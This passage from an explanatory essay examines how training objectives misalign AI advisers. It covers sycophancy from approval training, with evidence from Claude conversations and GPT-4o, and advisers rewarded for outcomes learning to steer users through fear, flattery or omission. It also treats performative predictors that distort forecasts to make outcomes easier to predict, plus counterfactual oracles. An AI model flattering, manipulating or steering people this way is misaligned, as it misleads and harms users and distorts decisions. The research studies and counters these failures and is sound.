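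The results matter for premise 4, that people will reject advice that offends their values, because participants tended to prefer the advice that had distorted their judgement. They rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live chats they trusted the endorsing model more. According to the preprint, they called the endorsing model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. Like the hospital planner's report, they left out information that might have made a reader doubt them. Here, though, if raters like endorsing replies, training on their ratings would favour the omission.

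### Ratings before and after regret

Evidence from real conversations comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work there or did the research with its staff, used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could disempower the user, meaning the user might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

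Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and under 1 per cent of those on software. In cases involving false beliefs, the assistant had most often agreed with something the user already believed, and it rarely invented facts. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution over dozens of exchanges.

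Sharma and colleagues compared these classifications with users' thumbs ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average, however, when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. When there were signs that users had come to hold a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

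This is the most direct evidence that approval and later judgement can differ, but it compares different conversations, so it cannot show how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Each thumbs rating also applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked.

The study also contains a result that favours current training methods. The researchers took one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering advice. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have favoured such answers, so the other qualities Anthropic trains for may be offsetting that preference. However, a model that already gives disempowering advice would keep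 giving it at about the same rate.

### Penalising flattery and consulting experts

One response to this evidence is to keep training on approval but subtract points for flattery. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer training away from sycophancy, and it later said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. In the café example, any penalty above 0.85 gives the candid answer a higher score than the flattering one.

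A penalty works only on flattery that a classifier can detect. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user, so a test for agreement would miss this flattery. Their classifier reliably distinguished open approval from open disapproval, but not implied approval from neutrality. Suppose a third answer never praises the woman's plan but helps her draft the transfer to her friend. If 60 per cent of raters prefer it to the candid answer, its reward is about 0.41 higher, and if the classifier misses it, training will favour it. The penalty will then have replaced open flattery with a subtler kind. A very large penalty would also discourage deserved approval, because some users are in the right and need to hear it.

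Another option is to have experts rate the answers. If 80 per cent of experienced restaurateurs preferred the candid answer, its reward would be about 1.39 higher than the flattering one's, and training would favour candour instead. This is an improvement where experts know how similar decisions usually turn out. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong were also experts, and their judgement was a better guide than the user trial.

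Experts still rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, and they see only what the user typed. A restaurateur may know how often cafés fail without knowing that the woman would gladly lose £5,000 to help this friend. For questions about how to live, it is hard to say who the experts are. Sharma and colleagues object to an assistant replacing a user's value judgements with its own, however well meant, and an assistant trained on expert approval could replace them with the experts'. The objective would account for more of the consequences, but it would still be incomplete and might leave out more about the person asking.

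### Rewarding later outcomes

If users give approval too early, developers could wait to see how the advice turns out and reward the advice that turned out well. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues recommend also including long-term social outcomes in the objective.

Measuring users' satisfaction later would catch the regretted messages in Anthropic's data, if users came back to report them. It would miss many of the false beliefs, because most users who had acted on a belief that Claude had helped to distort went on believing it, and they might be grateful for the advice a year later. Measuring outcomes such as health or savings avoids relying on people's opinions, but the results come slowly and depend on much besides the advice.

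A deeper difficulty would remain even with perfect measurement. Let a stand for what the user does after reading an answer y, and V(a) for the score that the result earns. The expected reward for the answer is then

E[reward | y] = Σₐ P(a | y) V(a)

Under approval training, the reward depends on whether the user likes the answer. Here it depends on what the user does, and the piano example showed that such an adviser gains by wording its answers to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training will reinforce whatever works best, whether that is accurate information, fear, flattery or selective omission. This gives the adviser a stake in the user's conduct, even if no one programmed it to want control over people.

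Suppose developers score the café advice by the woman's savings after a year. She will have £20,000 if she keeps the money and £15,000 on average if she invests it. A fair account of the risks leads her to keep it with probability 0.6, so its expected score is £18,000. An answer that exaggerates the risks raises the probability to 0.95 and the expected score to £19,750, so training favours the exaggeration. The score also leaves out the friendship, as the original flattering answer left out the danger to her savings. But the adviser now scores higher by talking her out of a choice she might have made for the friendship's sake.

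Wording alone can have a large effect on what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some or all of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, people had a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated subject. Compared with the control chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the AI could only write. The researchers had told it to persuade people, so the result does not describe ordinary advice. About four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but a short-lived effect would be enough for an adviser rewarded for a single purchase or vote.

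In the same team's experiments on political opinions, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up. If that also holds for personal advice, rewarding outcomes will not automatically favour true statements.

Defenders of outcome training can point out that a good doctor has a stake in whether patients take their tablets. Many people would want a medical assistant to put their recovery ahead of a five-star rating. But a doctor is also committed to honesty and to the patient's right to refuse, which no single measure of health includes. Sharma and colleagues mention the ethical training that medicine requires because doctors have so much influence over patients. Developers could add terms to the reward for honesty and for respecting the user's choices, but each term would need its own measure.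 A mistake in any of these measures would matter more than before, because the adviser would be rewarded for influencing what people do.

Developers therefore face a dilemma, because rewarding approval ignores what happens after the reader has seen the answer, while rewarding those later outcomes gives the adviser an incentive to steer them. Approval training also has some of the second problem, since the reader's reaction is itself an effect of the answer. LawZero, a research organisation developing Bengio's proposal, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please already teaches it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, meaning only that those consequences influence the outputs. This point is sound, but approval depends on how someone feels on reading an answer, whereas a reward for outcomes can depend on what that person does for years afterwards.

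### Giving up approval altogether

Developers could get information about outcomes from sources other than the adviser's own users. For example, they could use records of cafés that opened before the adviser existed to train it to estimate how often those cafés failed. The adviser's answers cannot change those records, so this training would not reward it for steering anyone.

LawZero proposes to build a system called the Predictor, which would receive a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and return the probability that it is true. The designers would never train it to hold a conversation, and they would use consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the answers it releases. LawZero argues that such a system would have no incentive to tell people what they want to hear. This is the designers' own argument, and their essay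 includes no experiment with the system.

Even if the design works, the user would lose part of what an adviser provides. The Predictor might estimate a 40 per cent chance that the café will close within two years, but the woman would have to think of each question herself and decide how much the answer matters. A conversational adviser might have raised a point she missed, such as whether her friend could repay her.

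The Predictor would also have to compete with assistants that people enjoy using. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions than people who talked to the critical one.

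## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

People act on forecasts, and their actions can change the event being forecast. A predictor selected for accuracy can then become more accurate by changing the world as well as by understanding it, even though accuracy seems the most harmless objective an adviser could have.

### How to reward an honest forecast

To reward accuracy, designers need a scoring rule, a formula that awards points to a forecast after the outcome. Take an event that either happens or doesn't, and let p be the probability that the forecaster reports. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast earns

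2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the event happens, and

2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it doesn't.

Let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes, and S(p, q) the score the forecaster should then expect. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, which is easiest to see after some rearranging:

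S(p, q) = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The report p appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent expects 0.58 points for reporting 70 per cent, 0.50 for reporting 50 per cent and 0.40 for reporting 100 per cent.

The sum of the first two terms measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 for an even chance to 1 for a certainty. The rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster can't influence these terms, as when forecasting tomorrow's rain.

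### Forecasts that move the odds

A performative prediction changes the probability of the outcome it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. In one of the paper's examples, a navigation service recommends a quick route after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it stops being quick.

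Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports p. A fixed point is a report for which f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after people react to it. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked which report earns the best expected score when the forecaster knows f. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

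f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2

This function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The scores in the table are calculated from the paper's function using the quadratic rule.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

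The newspaper scores best by reporting that a run is certain. This overstates the danger by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome becomes easy to predict, which raises the score by more than the overstatement lowers it. The newspaper could instead have published an accurate forecast of 10 per cent. Across 1,000 such banks, announcing certain runs instead of publishing that forecast would cause about 846 more runs and raise the newspaper's score by 0.072 per forecast.

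Restricting the predictor to accurate reports would not solve the problem, because forecasts of 10 per cent and 90 per cent earn the same score. The scoring rule compares forecasts with outcomes and has no term for what happens to the depositors. Rewarding accuracy seemed not to require specifying human values because a forecaster normally does not affect which outcome occurs. When the forecast does affect the outcome, leaving those values out makes the predictor's objective incomplete in the same way as a planner's.

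The logarithmic scoring rule, which is also strictly proper, gives much the same result. It awards a forecast the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Language models already train on an equivalent measure when they learn to predict the next word. Because the rule sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong, the best report about the bank falls to roughly 97 per cent, but the chance of a run is still about 94 per cent.

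The designers could add the missing value by subtracting, say, 0.1 times the probability of a run from the quadratic score. The predictor would then score best by reporting about 3 per cent when the real risk is 8 per cent. This is better for the bank, but it rewards the predictor for falsely reassuring depositors, and someone has to decide how much a run matters compared with accuracy. This makes the predictor more like a planner, because it now also depends on the designers getting the values right.

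### When there is only one fixed point

The bank has several fixed points, but using predictors only where there is one would not be enough to avoid the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world in which that is the only fixed point and some other report still scores higher.

Suppose a local newspaper forecasts whether a festival will sell out, and each 10 points in the forecast moves the real probability by 2 points:

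f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3)

The only fixed point, where the forecast matches the probability it produces, is 30 per cent, which scores 0.580 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 23.3 per cent scores higher, at 0.585, although it puts off a few buyers and lowers the real probability only to 28.7 per cent. If each 10 points in the forecast moved the probability by 4 points instead, the highest-scoring forecast would be zero, even though the festival would then have an 18 per cent chance of selling out.

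This follows from the rearranged formula, in which the penalty depends on the square of the gap. Near a fixed point, the penalty for a small misstatement is very small, while the change in the event's predictability is roughly proportional to the misstatement. A small enough misstatement in the right direction therefore raises the expected score. Under the quadratic rule, the exceptions are a forecast with no influence at that point and a fixed point of exactly 50 per cent, where predictability is lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the function f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best-scoring report is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

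They also prove limits on the error. Let L be the most that the real probability can change per unit of change in the report. In general, the error is at most L times the slope of the honest score S(p, p), divided by a lower bound on its curvature. For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, this becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

If L is below 1, there is a single fixed point p*, and the distance to it is also limited:

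|p − p*| ≤ L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|

In the first festival example, L is 0.2, and the best report is wrong by 5.3 points and is 6.7 points from the fixed point, exactly as far as the bounds allow. If L were 0.02, the error could not exceed 1 point. The logarithmic rule has a tighter limit, about 0.22L instead of 0.5L. Forecasts with little influence are therefore nearly honest under either rule, which is the best reply a defender of predictors can make to these results.

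For questions with two possible outcomes and any L, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But under such rules, the stakes are far higher at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. An AI trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes were low.

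Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L, and when L is small, the error designers must tolerate grows at least in proportion to L.

To gauge typical errors, the researchers simulated questions with five outcomes and randomly generated how the prediction influenced them. Across 948 completed runs, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Because the influence was arbitrary, the simulations show how large the errors might be in toy worlds, but they don't measure how much published forecasts influence real outcomes.

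### How a predictor can learn to steer

These results assume an expert who knows f and picks the best-scoring report. A real predictor may have no model of its readers, but selection can still favour reports that steer them. Suppose the newspaper tries two versions of its AI on two sets of 100 similar banks. The first always reports a 10 per cent risk, and 10 of its banks suffer runs. The second always reports that a run is certain, and about 95 of its banks suffer runs. An editor who compares only the scores will keep the second version.

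In practice, an editor would notice 95 failing banks. A forecast's influence on which films people watch, or on which party's supporters stay at home, would be much harder to notice because nobody sees what would have happened under a different forecast.

The steering version loses its advantage if training adjusts the forecast to the observed outcomes without giving credit for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several methods that do this. In one, the newspaper publishes a forecast p, observes how often runs follow, and uses that frequency, f(p), as its next forecast. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, the next two are about 47.6 and 44.6 per cent, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10 per cent. If the first is 70 per cent, they rise to 71.8 and then 73.8 per cent, and settle at 90 per cent.

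Both series end in accurate forecasts, and nothing in the method favours one over the other. Yet banks in the second series finish with a 90 per cent chance of a run because of the forecast the newspaper happened to start with. An honest predictor can still cause harm if its readers react badly. This is also true of designs that try to remove the incentive to steer, such as counterfactual oracles, which earn rewards only when nobody reads their answers, and LawZero's Scientist AI.

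### Harmful forecasts that look successful

Doctors can respond to a forecast in ways that harm patients, even when it comes from an ordinary statistical model trained on past patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep the treatment for the patients with the longest expected survival, who seem most likely to find it worth the side effects. Its researchers use old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate.

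Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now gives it only to patients whom it doesn't help.

The following numbers are illustrative. There are 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing cases treated |
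|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because this model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. These are 64 and 67 per cent under the old policy, and 78 and 73 per cent under the new one. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more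 patients died under the new policy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors begin to use it. They consider two groups of patients whom doctors previously treated alike, and a new policy that treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of some outcome. If treatment doesn't lower the chance of that outcome in either group, the model is self-fulfilling, whatever its AUC was on the old records.

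A useful model can show the opposite pattern. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors give them preventive drugs, and only 15 of them have heart attacks. The total falls from 50 to 25, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to about 0.56 because the two groups' outcomes are now more alike. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, heart attacks would rise again.

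A rising AUC can also be a good sign. If the cancer centre had previously treated nobody and then began treating the patients with the best predictions, a rise would mean that some of those patients had benefited. To interpret the change, the centre needs to know how its doctors treated patients before they had the model and whether the predicted outcome is desirable.

Checking calibration helps more in the radiotherapy case. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. Only 20 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive, so this check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after its introduction was useless for treatment decisions, because either doctors went on treating patients as before or the changes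 they made did not affect outcomes.

When a model loses calibration, the usual response is to retrain it on recent data. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, the next year's outcomes would match, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger than before. The forecast would have reached a fixed point, where acting on it produces the outcome it predicts, and evidence of the harm would remain only in the old records.

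The first model correctly predicted survival under the treatment patients had been getting. The mistake was to use predicted survival as a stand-in for how much a patient gains from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what will happen under each possible treatment. In the example, such a model would predict survival of 40 per cent with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it for fast-growing tumours, and 70 per cent either way for slow-growing ones. To test whether a model helps in practice, they recommend trials that randomly assign care-givers to work with or without it, then compare their patients' outcomes.

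The paper's example uses no patient data, and its theorems cover only two groups of patients who were all treated the same way before the model was introduced. Hospitals with more varied practices might see weaker effects. Still, its numerical experiments produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects.

### Why accurate forecasts are always possible and often undesirable

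Social scientists have long disagreed about whether anyone can forecast an event that the forecast itself influences. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts the debate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because the public could react in ways that made them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate forecasts exist, but they did not explain how to find such forecasts efficiently.

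Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them, by publishing forecasts and observing what follows. The outcome must lie within a known range, and the algorithm may choose its forecasts partly at random. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, even if people's reactions are not continuous.

The random element deals with cases that have no fixed point, where no single report stays accurate once people respond to it. Suppose a navigation service reports the chance that a bridge will jam. If the report is below 50 per cent, drivers use the bridge and it jams 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise they avoid it and it jams 30 per cent of the time. If the service switches at random between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, the bridge jams half the time, so the reports are right on average.

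The bridge jams on 70 per cent of the days when the forecast is 49.9 per cent. Perdomo's guarantee covers a set of tests chosen in advance, and his version for any finite set requires each test to vary continuously with the forecast, which excludes a test that looks only at those days. "Always achievable" therefore means that the forecasts pass the chosen tests, and a driver at the bridge may want more than that.

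He also proves that a predictor can pass the tests by perfectly matching the outcomes it leads to, yet explain none of the variation between people and have the largest average error of any predictor in the comparison. For example, suppose a school tells each pupil their chance of graduating, and each pupil's real chance becomes whatever the school reports, so f(p) = p. If the school tells everyone 50 per cent, half of them graduate and the forecast passes every test, although it is no better than tossing a coin for each pupil.

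The school could also tell all its pupils that their chance of graduating is 100 per cent, and they would all graduate, or that it is 0 per cent, and none would. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives the school no reason to prefer the first, even though the choice matters a great deal to the pupils.

Researchers distinguish two standards for predictors whose forecasts affect the outcome. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have lower error on the data its forecasts produced. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that its own release would produce. In the bank example, the stable forecasts of a run are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and the optimal forecast is 100 per cent. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who wants low error will usually prefer optimality. It would be worse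 for the bank's depositors, because it rewards the predictor for making people's behaviour easier to predict. Stability removes that reward, but it still allows forecasts to settle on a bad outcome.

### Evidence from schools and hospitals

The size of the problem depends on how much readers of a prediction can affect the event. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that feedback loops are less common in weather forecasting than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. A rain forecast can lead people to carry umbrellas, but it doesn't change the rain, so scoring rules work as intended. A flood predictor could be just as safe if it reported only the height of the river, but a prediction of how many people will drown can change that number by prompting an evacuation.

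Other forecasts are made in order to change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of hospitals that predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, so that staff can arrange extra care and prevent readmission. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict pupils' chances of graduating and offer help to those with low chances. Suppose a district predicts that each of 100 pupils has a 60 per cent chance of graduating. If 80 of them graduate after receiving help, the forecast was too low and the programme probably worked. If 60 graduate, the help probably made little difference, but a district that judged its system only by accuracy would prefer this result because the forecast was exactly right.

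The strongest sign of self-fulfilling forecasts in practice comes from intensive care, where doctors usually make the predictions. According to the review *Neurological prognostication after cardiac arrest*, most patients who survive the initial cardiac arrest die after doctors withdraw life support because they think the brain is unlikely to recover. Nobody can then observe whether the patient would have woken up, and the death appears to confirm the prognosis. An AI system trained on such records could learn that similar patients die, without learning that many died after a decision to stop treatment.

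*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, a cohort study, tries to estimate how many of the patients who died might have recovered, which these records can't show. Of 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 international experts reviewed those deaths and believed that 913 of the patients, or 64 per cent, would have had some chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The experts were judging outcomes that nobody observed, and the chances may have been small, so 913 is not an estimate of how many people would have lived. But the figure does show that a death after a pessimistic forecast is weak evidence that recovery was impossible.

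Some patients recover against expectations. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, reports cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients survived and recovered well. It also cites a study in which 14.5 per cent of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on a standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. Neither finding shows how often doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered. Many grim prognoses are presumably correct, and continuing treatment is a burden on patients who would not have wanted it.

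A direct way to check a prognosis is to follow patients whose treatment continues. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) used this design in several hospitals. It prevents the forecast from causing death by leading to the withdrawal of life support, although patients who stay on life support may differ from those who don't.

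Doctors can also limit the effect of an early forecast by waiting. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying decisions to withdraw life support for at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, because earlier predictions are so uncertain. In *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, an outside doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the formal prognosis and gives no recommendation about withdrawing life support. Before that prognosis, the treating doctors may not withdraw life support merely because they expect a poor outcome. The protocol separates prediction from recommendation, as designers of predictors propose to do with AI, but it also restricts what doctors may do with a forecast and when.

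## Predictors designed to ignore the effects of their answers

Hospitals weaken self-fulfilling forecasts by restricting what doctors may do after hearing one. The designer of an AI predictor can instead score it in a way that never depends on what readers do with an answer. Influencing readers then cannot improve the predictor's score. The counterfactual oracle does this by scoring only answers that nobody reads, and Scientist AI does it by training only on a fixed set of records.

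### Scoring the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set out the counterfactual oracle as a procedure. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random draw then decides whether to erase the answer, usually with a small probability. After an erasure nobody sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value of F and awards a score S(F, o). Without an erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is therefore

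R = I_E · S(F, o)

where E is the erasure and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

S has to be a proper scoring rule. For numerical answers, any strictly convex, smooth function g supplies one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

If the oracle expects F to be m on average, the slope of its expected score is (m − o)g″(o), so this score rises until o reaches m and then falls. Choosing g(o) = o² amounts to penalising the squared error.

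If ε is the probability of an erasure, the expected reward is ε times the expected score on erased occasions. The best answer is the same for any ε above zero. An unread answer cannot influence F, so the best answer is E(F | E), the average value F would have if nobody saw the forecast. Forecasting a bank run with certainty, which scored 0.892 for the newspaper's AI in the earlier example, would now score about −0.84 if the risk without a forecast were 8 per cent.

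The same method works for several questions at once, with the scores added together. It also works for a question such as "Which candidate is most likely to win?", where the oracle names a candidate and gives a probability. An honest answer scores g(o) on average, where o is the named candidate's chance of winning, so if g is increasing, the oracle does best by naming the candidate most likely to win. With g(o) = o², naming a candidate with a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25 on average, and naming one with a 30 per cent chance scores 0.09.

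### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i, so these base profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became

0.7 × base profit + 0.6 × forecast

A company with a base profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 therefore earned 7.8.

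The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Once the network has learned every base profit, the formula implies that each published forecast is too low by 0.3 times the base profit. This shortfall is 7.5 for the most profitable company, and the mean squared error across all 26 companies is about 19.1.

A forecast x that stayed accurate after publication would have to satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. A network that learned from published forecasts would approach 10.5, moving from 6 to 7.8 and then to 8.88. The counterfactual oracle stays at 6 because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. An investor who knew the formula could work out 7.8 from the published 6, but real investors seldom know how a market will respond.

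The formula also shows that an ordinary oracle can have several correct answers to choose from. Suppose it must name the most profitable of the 26 companies and may publish a forecast only for that company. A company with a base profit of 15 would earn 26.25 after a self-consistent forecast, more than the 25 that the leading company would earn without one. Eleven companies could each become the most profitable this way, so an oracle scored on published answers could name any of them and be right. The counterfactual oracle has only one best answer, the company with a base profit of 25.

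Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best with the oracle silent also scores best when people hear it. Whether it will rain tomorrow is such a question, but which company will be most profitable, in the example here, is not.

The network had a single layer of 128 hidden neurons and no model of its readers. The experiment confirms what the training aims at, but not whether a far more capable system trained this way would keep to that aim.

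### The incentive as a diagram

An influence diagram can be used to check for an incentive without knowing any numerical values. It connects an agent's decision, the reward it maximises and other relevant facts with arrows from cause to effect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define an agent as having an incentive to control some fact X if being able to control X would increase the maximum reward it could get. They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of numerical values gives the agent this incentive if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from X to the reward after deleting any information that an optimal decision would not use.

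For an ordinary question-answering system, the relevant chain is

answer → state of the world → reward

The reward also depends directly on the question and the answer, since whether an answer is correct depends on both the question and the facts. The first arrow gives the system a means of controlling the state of the world, and the second gives it an incentive to do so. The counterfactual oracle never has both arrows at once.

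| | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens, so it has no incentive to make the world more predictable. If the answer is erased, the oracle would still score better in a more predictable world, but an answer no one reads cannot bring that about.

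This conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a diagram may leave out a route by which the agent can influence its reward. A clerk who read the erased answers would create such a route. There would be another if the oracle's reward covered a whole year of questions. An answer that people read in March could then make June's outcomes easier to predict, and the oracle might earn a higher reward on an erased question in June. Each question therefore has to be a separate episode, with no reward carried over.

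### What the counterfactual oracle costs

Someone has to be able to score the erased answers, which limits the questions people can usefully ask. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the erased ones.

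Questions about which option is better are harder still. One proposal for an oracle that chooses a research project from a list is to fund its choice along with another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, so an omission in the judge's idea of a good project would carry over into the reward. The proposal also belongs to a different design, in which people read the answers that earn rewards, so it loses the protection that erasing those answers provides.

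Erasing an answer leaves the people who asked without advice. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast. A flood service that erased 1 per cent of its forecasts would need 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers, and on each of those 1,000 occasions a town would get no forecast. Erasing 10 per cent would produce the same 1,000 scores from 10,000 questions, but would leave a town without a forecast one time in ten.

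Predictors of this kind describe what would happen if nobody received their advice. This is often what people want from a warning, since a council deciding whether to evacuate needs an estimate of how many people would drown if it did nothing. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn now that everyone has seen the forecast.

Honest forecasts can still do harm, as in the radiotherapy example. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, the centre would still withhold treatment from those patients, and their survival would fall to 20 per cent. But the erased cases, in which doctors never see the forecast, would work like the control group in a trial. Doctors would continue to treat those patients, 40 per cent of them would survive, and comparing the two groups would show the harm. Retraining hid the harm with the ordinary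 model, but it would not do so here because the oracle learns only from the erased cases. This protection would weaken if doctors remembered from earlier forecasts that fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook and withheld treatment in the erased cases too.

The person asking also still chooses what the oracle predicts. A hospital manager who asks how long the waiting list will be under some plan will get an honest forecast, but it won't measure how much pain patients are in. Accuracy is as incomplete an objective as before, but the oracle can no longer raise its score by changing the things accuracy leaves out.

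### Separating facts from claims

A counterfactual oracle still learns from live questions, whereas the Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset and never from what happens after it answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest mathematical account of the design.

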